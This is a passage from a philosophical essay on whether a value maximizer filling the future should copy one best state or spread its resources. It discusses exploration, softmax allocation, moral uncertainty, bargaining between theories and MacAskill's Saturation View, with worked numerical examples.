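In the earlier example, one of the ten candidate states is worth 1,000 per unit and the others are worth 1. If the maximizer has 1,000 units and no way to learn which state is best, splitting them equally and betting them all on one state both have an expected total of 100,900. If it can first test each candidate with one unit, using 1% of its stock, and then put the other 990 units into the best one, it gets 991,009, almost ten times as much.

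This assumes that the maximizer can recognize value after creating it. Farmers can weigh a harvest, but a maximizer that has created a new kind of mind still has to judge how good that mind's life is. If it uses the theory behind the original score, the trial may reveal practical problems, such as unexpectedly high energy use, without revealing errors in the theory.

Copying can also be reversible. If the resources are general-purpose computers, the maximizer can run the winning design on all of them and replace it when it finds a better one. Suppose value builds up steadily over time, and the maximizer learns the true values of all hundred states after a tenth of that time. It gets 67.7 per unit for the first tenth and 75.1 for the rest, an average of 74.4. That is most of the benefit of perfect information, even though the maximizer never runs more than one kind of state at a time. If it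 had built hardware that could run only the first design, it would get 67.7 the whole time.

### The cost of delay

Testing takes time, and resources that sit idle may be lost. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Nick Bostrom estimates that every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies forgoes at least a hundred trillion potential human lives. This is a reason to start copying early, but not a decisive one, because galaxies last for billions of years and even a long delay loses only a small fraction of the total. Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

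The same exchange rate between value and delay applies to choosing a better state. Retesting all hundred states raises the value per unit by about 4%, from 67.7 to 70.5, which would justify a delay of around 40 million years. Retesting only the winner raises it by about 1%, which would justify around 10 million years. Real tests would presumably take much less time than either.

A shorter delay can still be too long if it brings other dangers, such as a rival taking the resources or the maximizer's own goals changing. A civilisation can avoid some of this risk by gathering resources before deciding what to do with them. It can also start with reversible copies and keep testing while they run.

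### The softmax proposal

Gavin Leech and Jan Kulveit (2022) combine exploration and spreading in a single proposal. They were writing for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often talk as if everyone should work on the top-ranked problem. Leech and Kulveit call this *argmax* prioritisation, after the mathematical function that returns the option with the highest value. They recommend *softmax* instead, which gives state i a share proportional to

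exp(mᵢ/T),

where mᵢ is the estimated value and T is called the temperature. At a very high temperature every option gets an equal share, and as the temperature approaches zero the top option gets everything. Someone using softmax to choose restaurants might go to the best one about 70% of the time, the second best 20% and the third best 5%. Leech and Kulveit suggest that a community should start at a high temperature and lower it as it learns, so that it gradually approaches argmax.

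A large community has several good reasons to spread its efforts. Returns diminish if everyone works on one problem, the community doesn't yet know all the options, and some opportunities disappear if nobody takes them up early. People also waste years if they switch careers whenever the ranking changes. Most of these reasons don't apply to a maximizer that has finished its search and believes that every copy adds the same value.

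Their argument from the optimizer's curse does apply to it. The top estimate is usually inflated, sometimes by more than a standard deviation, so the top few options may be in the wrong order. Softmax "softens the blow", they write, because the truly best option still gets some resources, but so do all the worse ones. In the hundred-state example, softmax at a temperature of 10 would give the winner only about 5% of the resources and yield about 55 per unit, compared with 67.7 for copying the winner.

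Softmax doesn't correct the estimates either. In the choice between states A and B, softmax at a temperature of 10 gives 73% of the weight to B, the noisier state, if the maximizer uses the raw scores. If it uses the posterior means of 65 and 58, A gets 67%. The maximizer therefore has to shrink its scores before using softmax, but once it has shrunk them, copying A would give the highest expected value.

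We can see what softmax adds by asking what it maximizes. If xᵢ is the share that goes to state i, softmax gives the largest possible value of

x₁m₁ + … + xₙmₙ − T(x₁ ln x₁ + … + xₙ ln xₙ).

Since the shares must add up to one, the derivative with respect to each xᵢ must equal the same constant at the maximum. This gives mᵢ − T(ln xᵢ + 1) = constant, so xᵢ is proportional to exp(mᵢ/T). The second part of the formula is T times the *entropy* of the allocation, a measure of how evenly it is spread. Softmax is therefore the right rule for a maximizer that values evenness for its own sake, with weight T. The formula doesn't account for uncertainty in the estimates unless the maximizer chooses T to reflect it, and Leech and Kulveit give no formula for doing so.

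For the same reason, softmax isn't hedging. Investors hedge stocks with bonds because bonds tend to hold their value when stocks fall. Softmax weights depend only on how good each option looks, not on whether the options are likely to fail together. Suppose ten designs from one family have errors with a correlation of 0.8, an eleventh design is unrelated, and all eleven are equally promising and equally uncertain. Softmax gives the unrelated design one eleventh, or 9%, while the allocation with the least variance gives it 45%.

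Leech and Kulveit anticipate the objection that a sensible maximizer would explore anyway. They agree that argmax can always be rescued by applying it to decision procedures instead of actions. A maximizer that compared "copy the winner now" with "test the top ten, then copy the best" would choose the second whenever the expected information justified the testing. They reply that people can't do this calculation well and in practice rely on a few organisations to rank the options for them. That is a fair defence of softmax as a rule of thumb for a community of busy people, but a civilisation about to fill galaxies with copies of one state has much more reason to do the calculation. Once further tests are no longer worthwhile, maximizing a linear objective still means copying the state with the highest posterior mean.

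## Mistakes about what is valuable

A posterior mean estimates how much value a state yields, so it depends on a theory of what value is. Suppose a maximizer accepts hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain matter. Shrinkage and retesting can help if it misjudges how much pleasure a design produces per joule. But if hedonism is false, the scores measure, perhaps very accurately, something that is only part of what matters or doesn't matter at all.

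### An error that every candidate shares

Suppose there is a 10% chance that experience requires a living body, in which case the designs in the hundred-state example, which are all software, have no experience and are worth nothing. This raises the chance that copying the winner yields less than 55 per unit from 3.6% to about 13%. Dividing the resources among the top ten designs lowers that chance only to about 10%, and adding more designs of the same kind can't lower it further, because they would all fail together. Dividing the resources also still reduces the expected value by 8%. Testing the designs again doesn't help either if the tests rely on the same theory of experience.

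People with different theories could disagree this sharply about a real outcome. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on dividing the universe among different values, imagines a region called "Sludge", where matter takes whatever form best satisfies our idealized values. It might contain no beings whose welfare matters. Sludge would be the best place in the universe under some theories and empty under others.

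A maximizer could also be wrong about whether copies add value. On a view that Nick Bostrom calls Unification, two identical experiences are one experience, so a million perfect copies of a blissful mind are worth no more than one. Bostrom argues against this view, as MacAskill notes in Forethought's later responses to critics of *The Saturation View*. But a maximizer could guard against the possibility that Unification is true while giving up almost nothing, by varying some trivial detail in each copy, such as the colour of an object in the background. Guarding against the possibility that hedonism is false is harder, because it usually means producing less pleasure.

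### Two theories, one stock of resources

Suppose the maximizer has a *credence*, or degree of belief, of 0.6 in hedonism and 0.4 in a rival theory on which only understanding matters. A state called bliss is worth 100 per unit under hedonism and nothing under the rival. A state called insight is worth 100 under the rival and nothing under hedonism. If x is the share of resources that goes to bliss, the expected value per unit is

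0.6 × 100x + 0.4 × 100(1 − x) = 40 + 20x.

Expected value is highest, at 60, when x is 1 and everything goes to bliss. A 60/40 split has an expected value of only 52, but it guarantees at least 40 whichever theory is true.

Splitting resources between bliss and insight does reduce risk here. Putting everything into bliss has a standard deviation of about 49 per unit, and so does dividing the resources among ten varieties of bliss. The 60/40 split has a standard deviation of about 9.8, because insight is valuable exactly when bliss is not. Splitting protects less when one theory is much more probable. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, a proportional split also gives up 8 in expected value, but it guarantees only 10.

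A maximizer can also use a single state to hedge between theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe Rebecca, who is evenly torn between hedonism and a theory on which a good life consists of self-realization. She could live for pleasure, devote herself to solitary study, or take a middle path, with one less cocktail on the beach than the life of pleasure and one less morning of contemplation than the life of study. They think she clearly should choose the middle path.

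Suppose that a mind could combine bliss and insight, and that it would be worth 70 per unit under either theory:

| Allocation | Value if hedonism is true | Value if the rival is true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bliss | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| 60% bliss, 40% insight | 60 | 40 | 52 |
| Half bliss, half insight | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All copies of the combined state | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Copying the combined state everywhere has the highest expected value, and its value doesn't depend on which theory is right. So doubt about what is valuable can be a reason to copy a different state without being a reason to copy several. This depends on how well bliss and insight fit into one mind. If the combined state were worth less than 60, copying bliss everywhere would have a higher expected value, and if it were worth less than 50, an equal split between bliss and insight would guarantee more.

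### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and his co-authors defend a rule called *maximizing expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness under a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. The rule averages each option's choiceworthiness across theories, weighted by the credence in each theory, and selects the option with the highest average. Without the combined state, the rule puts everything into bliss.

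Their main argument is that moral uncertainty should work like any other uncertainty. They imagine Sophie, who would never eat an animal that was a person but isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether she lacks facts about what chickens can experience or an account of what makes something a person. They argue that it would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken. A maximizer that is unsure whether a program feels pleasure could easily be just as unable to tell which kind of uncertainty it has. If moral and factual uncertainty call for the same rule, the risk-neutral case for copying one state applies to both.

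The rule doesn't always follow the most probable theory. Another of their characters, Charlie, firmly believes in hedonism but gives some credence to a theory on which friendship and achievement matter too. He can plug into a machine that would make his life slightly more pleasant but entirely fictional. Suppose he is 90% sure of hedonism. If hedonism is true, the machine raises the value of his life from 100 to 101, and if it is false, the machine lowers it from 100 to 20. Plugging in has an expected gain of 0.9 and an expected loss of 8, so he should stay out. A maximizer that removed every faculty except pleasure from a mind to save a little energy would be making the same mistake Charlie would make by plugging in.

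MacAskill and colleagues are open to a risk-averse version of their rule if risk aversion is also right for ordinary uncertainty. With Buchak's risk function r(p) = p², putting everything into bliss is worth 36, the 60/40 split 47.2 and an equal split 50. This kind of risk aversion therefore favors splitting, but not in proportion to credence.

They reject the simpler rule of acting on the most probable theory, partly because it depends on how we count theories. Suppose the maximizer notices that hedonism comes in two versions, which disagree only in rare cases, and gives each a credence of 0.3. The rival theory, at 0.4, is now the most probable, so a maximizer following the simpler rule moves all resources from bliss to insight. Expected choiceworthiness doesn't change, because both versions of hedonism still count in favour of bliss.

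### Comparing value across theories

The choice between bliss and insight depended on each theory's highest-ranked state having a value of 100. If insight were worth 200 under the rival theory, its expected value would be 80 and it would be copied everywhere instead of bliss. The two states tie when insight is worth 150 under that theory.

It's hard to say which number is right. A theory can imply that one difference in value is twice as large as another, but doubling all its numbers leaves those ratios unchanged. We may be able to use hedonism to compare two amounts of pleasure, and the rival theory to compare two amounts of understanding, and still not know from either how many units of pleasure equal a unit of understanding.

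An obvious exchange rate can also give absurd results. MacAskill and colleagues quote an example from Brian Hedden about total utilitarianism, which values the sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism, which values the average. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, the gain under the total view is 12 billion times the loss under the average view. Someone would have to be more than 99.99999999% sure of the average view to reject the policy.

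They reply that some comparisons are easy. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count can use their shared view of human welfare as a common unit. Two hedonists who disagree only about software could similarly use the pleasures of living creatures. But there is no such common unit for pleasure and understanding.

Where theories aren't comparable, they propose rescaling them so that each one's values have the same variance across the options. This gives each theory equal weight before credences are applied. In the example with insight at 200, rescaling makes the two theories' top-ranked states equal in value again, and everything goes to bliss. With only two states, this method always puts everything into the state that the more probable theory ranks higher.

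### Letting the theories bargain

Many donors handle moral uncertainty by splitting their money. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, define *Proportionality* as follows: if one has x% credence in a theory, one uses x% of one's resources as it recommends. They report that the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have pledged billions of dollars, appear to follow something like it. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* splits a donor's earnings in the same proportions as the example here, with 60% going to global health charities and 40% to helping future generations.

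To justify such splits, Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine that each theory has a representative who owns a share of the resources equal to the credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make deals. When bliss and insight are the only options, neither representative has anything to offer the other, so the 60/40 split stands.

The model departs from Proportionality when both sides could do better than with a proportional split. In one case, a donor, Jane, is evenly torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and a theory on which creating anyone is bad. In an earlier draft, Kaczmarek and colleagues give a fertility programme and a contraception programme each a value of 10 under one theory and −10 under the other, while bed nets against malaria are worth 3 under both. Splitting her money equally between the two programmes yields zero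 under both theories, so the representatives agree to spend everything on bed nets.

They select the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the proportional split, a method from the mathematician John Nash. If we copy only the combined state, worth 70 under either theory, the gains over the 60/40 split are 10 and 30, a product of 300. Moving about 5% of the resources back to bliss raises the product to its maximum of about 305. So even this rule, which they designed to support splitting, would put about 95% of the resources into one state if a good enough compromise existed.

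Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a version of Nash's method that raises each gain to the power of the credence. If failing to agree would leave both theories with nothing, the maximizer chooses the x that maximizes

(100x)^0.6 × (100(1 − x))^0.4.

The logarithm of this expression has the derivative 0.6/x − 0.4/(1 − x), which is zero at x = 0.6, so the best split is again 60/40. Multiplying every value under one theory by ten multiplies the product by the same factor for every x, which leaves the best split unchanged. The maximizer therefore doesn't need an exchange rate between pleasure and understanding. It also can't lose its whole stock to an improbable theory with enormous stakes, such as a religion in which a donation saves souls from eternal damnation.

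The answer depends on what would happen without an agreement. If half the resources would go to bliss anyway and the rest would sit idle, the bargain would give bliss 80% instead of 60%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the bargaining is only a metaphor, so there may be no fact about what would happen without an agreement. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining.

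The result of the bargain also depends on whether it covers all regions together or each one separately. In *Stratified Utopia*, everyday human values get the region near Earth, and values that scale with resources get the distant galaxies. Each side could get about 99% of what it wants, because the everyday values need only a small region. A maximizer that divided each region separately in proportion to credence would miss this deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this dependence on how we divide up a decision the *problem of small worlds*.

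Kaczmarek and colleagues think that moral uncertainty calls for a good compromise more than a good gamble. Compromise is natural between people, who can complain about unfair treatment, but a false theory has no interests. If hedonism is false, the 60% of resources spent on bliss is wasted. The case for a proportional split is stronger when the theories can't be compared, because the maximizer then can't calculate how much expected value the split loses.

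### Whether the liking for variety is a hedge

A world of copies might seem so bleak because people sense that variety is safer when we are unsure which theory of value is right, and mistake this for a judgement that variety is good in itself. MacAskill doubts that this fully explains the reaction, because Homogeneity, the world of copies, still seems worse to him after he allows for uncertainty.

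That reply assumes he can set the uncertainty aside. Paolo Lammens, commenting on Forethought's EA Forum post, doubts that people can do this with boredom. He argues that people have never experienced anything like an activity that never becomes dull, so their ordinary dislike of repetition returns even when a thought experiment rules boredom out. A lifelong habit of hedging could persist in the same way.

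But the debunking explanation also has a weakness, because the best hedge might be for everyone to live a copy of one rich life, full of pleasure, friendship and achievement. Homogeneity could be such a world, since its inhabitants are copies of the best-off person in Variety. Someone who only wanted to hedge might therefore have little reason to object to it.

MacAskill also offers a positive argument. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any replica of it, and reaching the South Pole for the first time seems a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. If making a new kind of thing exist has special value, creating a new kind of experience might too. A commenter on the EA Forum post is not persuaded, and doesn't care whether a polar bear in the distant Arctic takes a route that no bear has walked before if its welfare is exactly the same as on any other route.

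### The Saturation View

MacAskill's own theory, the *Saturation View*, makes variety part of what the maximizer is trying to produce. Each experience has a place on a map of possible experiences, with similar ones close together. An experience adds value to its own region, but the more welfare the region already contains, the less each addition is worth. A region's value can approach a ceiling but never reach it.

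Forethought illustrates this with a toy model. The map is a three-by-three grid, and each cell stands for one type of experience. The centre cell is for experiences with almost no welfare, good or bad. Each experience of the other eight types spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. If a cell receives a total of x units of positive welfare, its value is

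x / (x + 1),

which is always less than 1. Negative welfare works the same way, and the model subtracts it.

A type in the middle of a side can reach six cells, counting its own, while a type in a corner can reach only four. A uniform world is therefore always worth less than 6, however many copies it contains, whereas a varied world can approach 9. If T is the total welfare, a uniform world at the middle of a side is worth 6T/(T + 6). The table compares this with a world that divides the same total equally among the eight types:

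| Total welfare | Value of the uniform world | Value of the varied world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 60 | 5.45 | 7.71 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |

When total welfare is very low, variety hardly matters. But a varied world with a total welfare of only 20 is worth about 6.04, more than any uniform world could be worth.

The Saturation View gives a reason to spread resources even when the scores contain no errors. Suppose the states from the first section that are worth 15 and 14 per unit fill separate cells, and a maximizer knows these values exactly. If it wanted only the largest sum, it would give all 1,000 units to the better state. On the Saturation View with the toy formula, it would give about 491 units to the better state and 509 to the other. The better state gets slightly less because it fills its cell faster.

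The toy model exaggerates how early the spreading should start. MacAskill thinks a realistic map would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, and that value should rise almost in proportion to welfare until near-duplicates are very numerous. One formula he suggests is

x / (1 + x^k)^(1/k).

With k = 10, this stays within about 0.01% of a straight line even halfway to the ceiling. A maximizer with modest resources would then still do best by putting nearly all of them into the top state, and would spread them to other states only once it had enough to fill the top state's region.

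A maximizer would also need the map. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that the map isn't based on any independent facts about the world. MacAskill largely accepts this, and describes the map's parts as structures that "generate the axiology we want", an axiology being a theory of which outcomes are better. This gives the maximizer a new way to go wrong. It would have to decide whether the joy of hearing one symphony is a near-duplicate of the joy of hearing another, and measuring the listeners more carefully would not reveal a mistake.

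MacAskill's default version of the view treats good and bad experiences alike. If the copied state turns out to involve suffering, then once the world contains enough near-copies of it, one more makes the world almost no worse. He calls this the "cheap suffering" problem. On the version he prefers, it would arise only with astronomical numbers of near-copies, but he still considers the difficulty of handling very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view. If he let suffering add up without limit instead, the view would again support extreme sacrifices to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough amount of suffering.

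### In defence of a uniform future

Some people think that a world of copies of the best life is the best future. As described earlier, Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off, so ranking Variety higher violates the Pareto principle. MacAskill keeps a restricted version of that principle. If two worlds contain the same experiences of the same types, and one has more welfare for some and no less for any, that world is better. But turning varied people into copies changes the types, so the restricted principle doesn't apply.

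MacAskill also compares a world to a single life. Someone who chooses many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one is, in a sense, making some moments of their life worse. During one of those lesser moments, they could complain about not getting the best one, but he thinks this complaint would miss what makes the whole life good. Utilitarians often deny that the boundaries between people matter morally. In Forethought's responses, he argues that if they are right, we should judge a world of many lives as we would judge one long life.

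A commenter on those responses reaches the opposite answer by imagining making the choice themselves. They wouldn't check whether anyone had already had an identical experience before accepting a good one. With no memory of having had either, they would also choose an amazing experience over a slightly less amazing one every time. This seems closer to Homogeneity than MacAskill's example of a long life, because nobody in a world of copies lives through the repetition. MacAskill accepts that his view probably won't persuade people who don't share his intuition, but he asks them to consider the other problems it could solve.

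Tobias Häberli raises a related objection on the EA Forum. He points out that on the Saturation View, a deeply happy life could add almost nothing to the world because enough similar lives exist in a distant galaxy that nobody will ever observe. The draft he was commenting on had already argued that lives affect each other's value only when they are very similar and exist in enormous numbers, so in most situations the view gives the same result as adding up the value of each life. But the results differ when a maximizer fills galaxies with copies of one state.

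A maximizer could also give some credence to the Saturation View. Suppose the varied states yield 5% less welfare on average than the best state. Choosing variety then loses 5% of the achievable value under simple addition, while choosing uniformity loses about a third under the toy version of the Saturation View with a very large stock. If the maximizer counts the best achievable outcome as equally valuable under both theories, variety has the higher expected choiceworthiness once credence in the Saturation View exceeds about 13%. That threshold could be much higher or lower with a different exchange rate between the theories.
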